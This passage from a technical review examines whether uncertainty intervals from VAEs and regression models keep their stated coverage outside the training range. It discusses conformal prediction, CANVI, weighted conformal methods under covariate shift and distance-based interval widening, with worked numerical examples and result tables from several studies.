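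For many parameters, the posterior samples in this case lay partly or entirely outside the training range. The simulations used a uniform prior over that range, so the exact posterior gives zero probability to any value outside it. The network was therefore extrapolating, not approximating the posterior defined by its training. Extrapolating helped it match the density, but Bayes' rule no longer justified the spread of its samples.

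The uniform prior also affects the design of a coverage test. For aluminium simulated with n = 2.25, just above the training range, even exact Bayesian inference with the training prior would give intervals that end at 2.2 or below, so coverage would be zero. A test that changes the noise but keeps the parameters within the training range is milder, because the prior still allows the true values.

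### Neutron-star models with named latent variables

Another way to obtain a latent variable with a true value is to train it to equal a known quantity. In *Data-Driven Generation of Neutron Star Equations of State Using Variational Autoencoders*, Ross, Zhao and Reddy (2026) trained two latent variables to equal the largest mass a neutron star can have before it collapses and the radius of a neutron star with 1.4 times the mass of the Sun. A third latent variable was free to represent whatever these two leave out. A few months later, Zhao and colleagues developed the approach further, using more than 500,000 simulated equations of state.

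Neither model allows a coverage test, because neither has a latent variable with both a learned interval and a true value to compare it with. The widths of the two named variables aren't learned. Ross and colleagues treat each variable as a single point, and Zhao and colleagues give each a fixed variance close to zero. The free variable has a learned width, but there is no true value for it.

Both papers draw uncertainty bands around decoded equations, based on the average error in tests. Ross and colleagues decoded a well-known equation of state and reported a maximum mass of 2.043 ± 0.002 solar masses. The exact value is 2.046, just outside that range. They also reported a radius of 11.715 ± 0.018 kilometres, a range that includes the exact value of 11.717.

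One miss in two is unsurprising for bands of this kind. If errors are Gaussian, a band extending one mean absolute error on each side of the prediction contains the true value only about 58% of the time, compared with 68% for one standard deviation. The band also has the same relative width for every equation, so it can't widen for an unusual one.

Zhao and colleagues tested extrapolation by using the decoder to generate equations of state for stars outside the training range. Maximum masses in the training data ranged from 1.95 to 2.27 solar masses, and they requested 1.9 and 2.3. They also requested an unusually small radius. The decoder still produced usable equations of state, but the masses and radii computed from them matched the requested values less closely than inside the training range. The test measured reconstruction and included no intervals. For their main purpose, they avoided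 extrapolation by setting the lower limit on maximum mass in the training data slightly below two solar masses, because astronomers have observed neutron stars of about that mass.

Astronomers have also measured calibration in a related kind of model without VAE-style latent variables. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images from the Legacy Survey*, trained a network on simulated telescope images to output a distribution over the position, brightness, type and shape of each star and galaxy. They describe its calibration as "good but not perfect". Their training and test images came from the same simulation, and they expect real images to differ somewhat from it.

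Among the VAEs in these studies, coverage has been measured only for the plate-impact network, and only on data similar to its training data. The best measurements of coverage under distribution shift come from other regression models.

### Other regression models outside their training range

Two studies from 2026 measured how the coverage of prediction intervals changes when inputs fall outside the training range. Neither study tested a VAE. Their models predict a single number from one or a few inputs, and the intervals are for that number.

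Haußmann and colleagues compared four methods on a function of one input: a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network, an ensemble trained to keep its members different from one another, and a neural network with conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out data. All four had close to the stated coverage inside the training range, but clearly deviated from it when the test also included points outside that range.

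They also computed pulls, which are errors divided by the reported standard deviation. For a calibrated Gaussian forecast, the pulls have a standard deviation of 1. The measured pulls had this standard deviation inside the training range, but their distribution became wider and distorted for every method once the outside points were included.

These results pool the points inside and outside the training range, so they can understate how poor coverage is outside it. For example, if half of the test points are inside the range, with 95% coverage, and pooled coverage is 75%, then coverage outside the range is 55%.

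Lawal and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. For each dataset they chose a physical variable, such as the age of concrete or the speed of a ship, and tested the methods at three levels of difficulty. The first used a random split of the data. The second was a soft shift, in which the test data favoured one end of the variable but still overlapped with the training data. The third was a hard shift, in which the test data came from a range or set of conditions absent from training. The table gives average coverage over the seven datasets for nominal 95% intervals. Interval widths are given as fractions of the target's full range.

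| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

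Coverage on the random split barely predicts coverage under the hard shift. The Bayesian network and the ensemble both had 96% coverage on the random split, and both lost more than a third of it under the hard shift. Under the soft shift, the ensemble covered 91% of test points overall but only 81% in the worst subgroup of each dataset, so the average understates the drop for some subgroups.

#### Why the intervals failed

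Methods based on decision trees predict a constant beyond the range of their training data. In one dataset on the heating needs of buildings, the training buildings had up to 25% glazing and the test buildings had 40%. Heating needs rise with glazing, but a random forest predicted 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre at 40%, the same as at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. Its interval did not shift either, and its coverage was 0.02. Two other tree methods had the same coverage.

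The Gaussian process failed in a different way, because its kernel determines how fast its intervals widen. Performance on familiar data was not a reliable basis for choosing a kernel that would work outside them. On a ship-engine dataset, a Gaussian process with a fixed RBF kernel covered every test point under the hard shift, but its intervals were 1.99 times as wide as the target's range. Choosing the kernel by its performance on familiar data reduced the width to 1.39 times the range, but also reduced coverage to 0.80. On the heating data, the same procedure raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48.

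Under the hard shift, the ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets. Its average coverage was still only 0.60, because the members disagreed too little. Multiplying all the widths by a constant might correct the intervals, but Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a constant fitted to familiar data would be large enough.

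Coverage can also fall when the inputs look familiar. In one dataset, the task was to estimate carbon monoxide in city air from a cheap sensor's readings. The training data ended in November and the test data covered the winter. No more than 1.6% of the test points lay outside the training range on any single input, but cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor responded to the gas. Coverage fell to between 0.71 and 0.92 for the 11 methods that always return an interval. The Gaussian-process methods did worst, probably because the width of their intervals depends on distance from the training inputs, which had barely changed. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could miss this kind of shift for the same reason.

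No method was reliably best. Under the hard shift, Lawal and colleagues found no significant difference in how the methods ranked by Winkler score, although seven datasets are too few to rule out a difference. Tuning did not help much either. Improvements on held-out familiar data correlated with improvements on the random split (rank correlation 0.33) and under the soft shift (0.40), but not under the hard shift (0.04).

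The prior over the weights, the decoder's variance far from the training codes, and β also affect the width of a VAE's intervals. People often choose these settings by their performance on validation images from the same source as the training data. The engineering results give reason to doubt that this would improve coverage outside that source. One can test this directly in a simulated problem like the plate impacts, where the true parameters are known for every shifted image, by counting how often the intervals contain them.

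## Correcting intervals with held-out data

Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain the true value in only 83% of held-out cases. The user could widen every interval by the same factor until they cover 95% of those cases. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns this idea into an algorithm that guarantees coverage no matter how wrong the model is. It requires held-out cases with known true values, and new cases from the same source.

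### The algorithm

The most common version, split conformal prediction, leaves the trained model unchanged. Suppose the model predicts a mean μ and standard deviation σ for a quantity y, such as a digit's slant.

1. For each of n held-out cases, compute the score |y − μ|/σ, which is the error in predicted standard deviations.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is 0.95(n + 1) rounded up. Call this score q.
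3. For each new case, report the interval μ ± qσ.

With 99 held-out cases, k is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 2.8, the intervals widen from ±1.96 to ±2.8 predicted standard deviations. If it is 1.2, they narrow to ±1.2. With 18 cases or fewer, k is larger than the number of cases, and the method can guarantee 95% coverage only with an infinite interval.

The correction multiplies every σ by the same factor, so it can't fix the problem when σ is large for the wrong images. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) notes that a poor uncertainty estimate leads to wide conformal intervals.

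### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the model is inaccurate.

The correction assumes that the data are exchangeable. Independent draws from one source are, but neighbouring video frames or map locations generally aren't. *MCMC-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Generative Inference for Spatially Varying Coefficient Models* (2026) applies the correction to a deep generative model's predictions at new locations, and acknowledges that spatially dependent data violate the assumption. Lawal and colleagues, working with jet engine data, held out whole engines because readings from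 the same engine are correlated.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible held-out sets. With 99 cases, the coverage from a single set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is also an average over inputs. The earlier intervals already covered 95% of all 200 digits, so conformal prediction would barely change them, even though they covered only 60% of the 20 blurred ones. Calibrating separately on the blurred digits would help, but with only 20 of them, q would be their largest score.

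The same applies to averages over parameters. In the plate-impact study by Bell and colleagues, one parameter's intervals were too narrow and another's too wide. A single correction factor for both would be close to 1, so it would fix neither set of intervals.

### How a shift defeats the correction

Suppose the held-out errors, divided by their predicted standard deviations, are normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1.43. The original ±1.96 intervals then cover 83% of cases, and the corrected ±2.8 intervals cover 95%.

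Now suppose that new inputs add a bias of 5 in the same units. An interval contains the true value only if the random part of the error lies between −7.8 and −2.2, which happens about 6% of the time. Restoring 95% coverage would require intervals of about ±7.35. Fewer than one held-out case in a million would have an error that large, so no one could tell from the held-out scores that the intervals need to be this wide.

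In the one-pixel model whose real slope drops beyond z = 3, the bias reaches this size at about x = 8.7, where the true latent value is 5.7 and the posterior mean is 3.5.

Haußmann and colleagues state that conformal intervals don't control extrapolation outside the range of the held-out data. In the engineering comparison by Lawal and colleagues, conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test points on every dataset when the data were split at random. Under the hard shift, the 11 methods that always return an interval, including three conformal ones, each averaged at most 75% coverage.

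### Intervals for latent factors

To calibrate latent intervals, a user needs held-out images with known latent values, which a generator can supply. Sankaranarayanan, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) calibrated intervals this way in *Semantic uncertainty intervals for disentangled latent spaces*, using StyleGAN2, an image generator that isn't a VAE. Some of StyleGAN2's latent variables each control one visible feature, such as hair colour or glasses.

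They damaged the generated images by masking parts or lowering the resolution, then trained an encoder to recover the latent values. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a best guess f and estimated lower and upper quantiles. Calibration stretches all the intervals around f by a common factor λ:

from f − λ(f − lower quantile) to f + λ(upper quantile − f)

The method chooses the smallest λ for which the average share of latent values outside their intervals, plus a safety margin, is at most 10%. With 5,000 held-out images, the simplest version of this margin is 1.5 percentage points. The margin makes the guarantee hold for at least 90% of possible held-out sets.

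This guarantee applies to the average share of latent variables covered, so with ten variables, the intervals could always miss the one for glasses and still meet the target. The intervals widened for images with lower resolution, as they should. But the encoder's training images had included reductions in resolution of up to 32 times, the strongest in the test, so this result doesn't show how the intervals behave under damage the encoder wasn't trained on.

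For real photographs, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues estimated the latent values by searching for ones that reproduced each photograph, then added the estimates to the calibration set. Any guarantee then applies to the estimates, which may be wrong because different latent values can produce the same image.

The same procedure would work for a VAE. One would draw z from the prior, generate an image, and compare the encoder's μ and σ with the original z. This could correct the average undercoverage caused by the encoder's errors or its independence assumption, but only for images that the decoder generates. If the decoder models real images incorrectly, the calibration set contains the same error.

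*Beyond Prediction* (2026) calibrates a set of plausible observations, so it does not need known latent values. It then keeps every latent value that is consistent with that set under the forward model, the rule linking latent values to observations. In a VAE the forward model would be the decoder, so this approach also depends on the decoder being correct.

### CANVI

*Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to approximate posteriors for the parameters θ of a simulator. Its method, CANVI, draws new pairs of parameters and observations from the simulator and gives each pair the score 1/q(θ|x), where q is the approximate posterior. The corrected region contains every θ for which q(θ|x) exceeds a cutoff, so it can have separate pieces when q has several peaks. If q is exact, the corrected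 region is the smallest one with 95% posterior probability.

CANVI can also compare several approximate posteriors and choose the one with the smallest regions. Because this choice uses the calibration data, the method then recalibrates on a fresh set of simulations.

Patel and colleagues tested three training objectives on a two-parameter time-series model and an eleven-parameter simulator of galaxy spectra. The importance-weighted bound is a tighter version of the ELBO, and the last objective trains q directly on simulated pairs. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% regions before correction and their estimated size afterwards.

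| Training objective | Time series, coverage before | Time series, size after | Galaxies, coverage before | Galaxies, size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 4% | 1.3 | 68% | infinite |
| Importance-weighted bound | 41% | 1.4 | 92% | 1.4 billion |
| Simulated pairs | 93% | 0.75 | 95% | 5.4 million |

After correction, coverage was between 94.6% and 95.5% in all six cases. However, Patel and colleagues call the corrected galaxy regions for the first two objectives too large to be informative, so correct coverage doesn't necessarily make a poor posterior useful. The 4% may not be typical of VAEs, because the simulator was fixed, whereas a VAE's decoder can adapt to the encoder during training.

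The density score also differs from the score |y − μ|/σ in that its intervals span fewer standard deviations when the posterior is wider. For a Gaussian posterior, a cutoff that gives an interval of ±2.8σ when σ is 0.1 gives ±2.4σ when σ is 0.3 and only ±1.8σ when σ is 1. If an encoder correctly widens its posterior for an unfamiliar image, the density score partly undoes the widening.

The guarantee also assumes that the simulator is right. Patel and colleagues leave incorrect simulators to future work.

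### Calibrated but wrong

The prior isn't the only wrong posterior that has correct coverage at every level. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, prove this for linear Gaussian models. In the one-pixel model, the exact posterior has mean 0.4x and variance 0.2. Replace the mean with ax, for any number a. The error z − ax then has two independent parts: the posterior noise, with variance 0.2, and the bias (0.4 − a)x. Since x has variance 5, the total variance is

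0.2 + 5(0.4 − a)²

A model that outputs this variance has correct coverage on average for any value of a. With a = 0, it outputs the prior. With a = 0.2, its mean is half the correct value and its variance is 0.4, twice the correct value. Its 95% intervals then cover the true z 99% of the time at x = 0, 70% at x = 5, and almost never at x = 20. Conformal prediction would leave these intervals unchanged, because their average coverage is already correct.

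Remy and colleagues therefore developed a training loss that is zero only when the model equals the true posterior. For each observation, a rule picks a reference point in the space of possible answers. A ball around this point just reaches the true answer, and the model's samples show what share of its probability lies inside. If the posterior is correct, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The loss is the average, over many rules, of

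∫ (F(α) − α)² dα, from α = 0 to 1

where F(α) is the fraction of cases in which the share is at most α.

A single rule isn't enough, because errors at different observations can cancel. Suppose two observations are equally common, and regions that should have 50% coverage have 70% at the first and 30% at the second. The average is 50%, so it doesn't show the error. Another rule might give 60% and 40%. Using the original rule at the first observation and the other rule at the second gives an average of 55%, which does show the error. The loss therefore includes rules that divide the observations at random and move the reference point differently on each side.

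The loss requires only samples from the model, so it could be used to train a conditional VAE. Remy and colleagues tested it on other generative models, including diffusion models for three imaging problems. These diffusion models were all strongly overconfident at first, and training with the loss widened their posteriors by 15 to 58%. On a separate calibration score, the loss brought all three into the range expected of a calibrated model, while two established losses did so for only one.

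For MRI scans, the improvement depended on generating each image in 20 steps, as in training. With 100 or 500 steps, the model scored worse than one trained without the loss, so part of the correction probably compensated for errors caused by using few sampling steps.

The theorem applies only to observations that the training distribution can produce. A model can have zero loss and still give a wrong posterior for any other observation.

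### Reweighting the held-out cases

If the new inputs differ from the held-out ones but overlap with them, the user can give more weight to the held-out cases that resemble the new data. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each score by

w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the held-out data

The method then takes a weighted quantile of the scores. The new case's true score is unknown, so the method sets it to infinity and includes the case's weight in the quantile.

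For example, suppose 90 of the 99 held-out digits are sharp and 9 are blurred, while half of the new digits are blurred. Each blurred held-out digit should then count ten times as much as a sharp one, so the held-out digits have a total weight of 90 + 90 = 180. A new sharp digit adds a weight of 1, and its interval is finite. A new blurred digit adds 10, bringing the total to 190. The held-out scores then make up only 94.7% of the weight, less than the 95% required, so the interval is infinite. With ten times as many held-out digits, it would be finite.

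Unequal weights also make the quantile less precise. The effective number of cases, commonly calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², is 33 for the 99 digits in this example.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal intervals on measurements of aircraft-wing noise with five inputs. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target had 90.2% coverage on familiar data and 82.2% after a shift. Weighting by the exact density ratio raised coverage after the shift to 90.8%, and weighting by an estimated ratio raised it to 91.0%. They estimated the ratio with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, so they needed new inputs but not the true outputs for them.

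The coverage guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Every kind of input in the new data can also occur in the held-out data.
- The density ratio is known, at least up to a constant.
- The relation between the input and the true value hasn't changed.

Digits slanted by 80 degrees violate the overlap assumption if no held-out digit is slanted by more than 45. Even when the data overlap, the held-out set may contain too few relevant cases. In the one-pixel model, about one draw in 740 lies beyond z = 3. A finite 95% interval for inputs from that region requires at least 19 such cases, which means collecting about 14,000 held-out cases in total.

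The density ratio is also hard to estimate for images because they have so many pixels. Estimating it from the latent codes would reduce the number of dimensions, but an image of a shoe would get the same weight as an image of the digit 4 if the encoder gave them the same code.

Lawal and colleagues found that on the five datasets where the hard shift required extrapolation, the weighted method gave an infinite interval for 98% of test points. They regard this as a legitimate safety response, since the held-out data contain no information about errors there. The few finite intervals weren't always reliable, and on the concrete dataset they covered only 67% of cases. Exact weights produced infinite intervals just as often as estimated ones, so the cause was the small effective number of cases.

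The method can't detect a change in the relation between input and true value, such as when a sensor ages. The new inputs still overlap with the held-out ones, so the method returns finite intervals even though their guarantee no longer holds.

### Widening intervals with distance

*Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation under Limited Data* (Chen and Ferson, 2026) instead extrapolates the size of the error. Its method measures how far each input is from the training mean using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread and correlations of the data. It computes error scores for a calibration set that includes many points near the edge of the training data. Then it fits two polynomial functions of the distance, one above all the scores and one below.

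For a new input within the training range, the method sets the allowed error halfway between the two polynomials. Outside that range, it uses the upper polynomial. The prediction is then a band between two cumulative distributions, wide enough to include every distribution within the allowed error of the original prediction.

In tests on eight tabular datasets, the bands contained every observation, both near the training data and farther away, but they were often extremely wide. The table gives their average width divided by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the target.

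| Dataset | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Concrete strength | 2.49 | 13.0 |
| Power-plant output | 65.4 | 75.0 |
| Ship propulsion | 235 | 242 |

A band 13 times as wide as almost the whole range of concrete strengths is of little use to an engineer. Full coverage also wasn't hard to achieve on these tests, since a simpler method that averages over sampled network weights reached it for unfamiliar inputs on five of the eight datasets.

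Chen and Ferson describe the predictions as valid under distribution shift, but this holds only if the error stays below the extrapolated polynomial and distance indicates where the model fails. Pixel distance may not indicate this for images, since images of house numbers could lie closer to the mean of CIFAR-10 than its own photographs do.

The one-pixel model violates the assumption about error growth. The decoder is correct up to z = 3, so errors in that range don't increase with distance. An upper polynomial that follows them closely would be nearly flat, and extending it past z = 3 would not show that the slope changes there.
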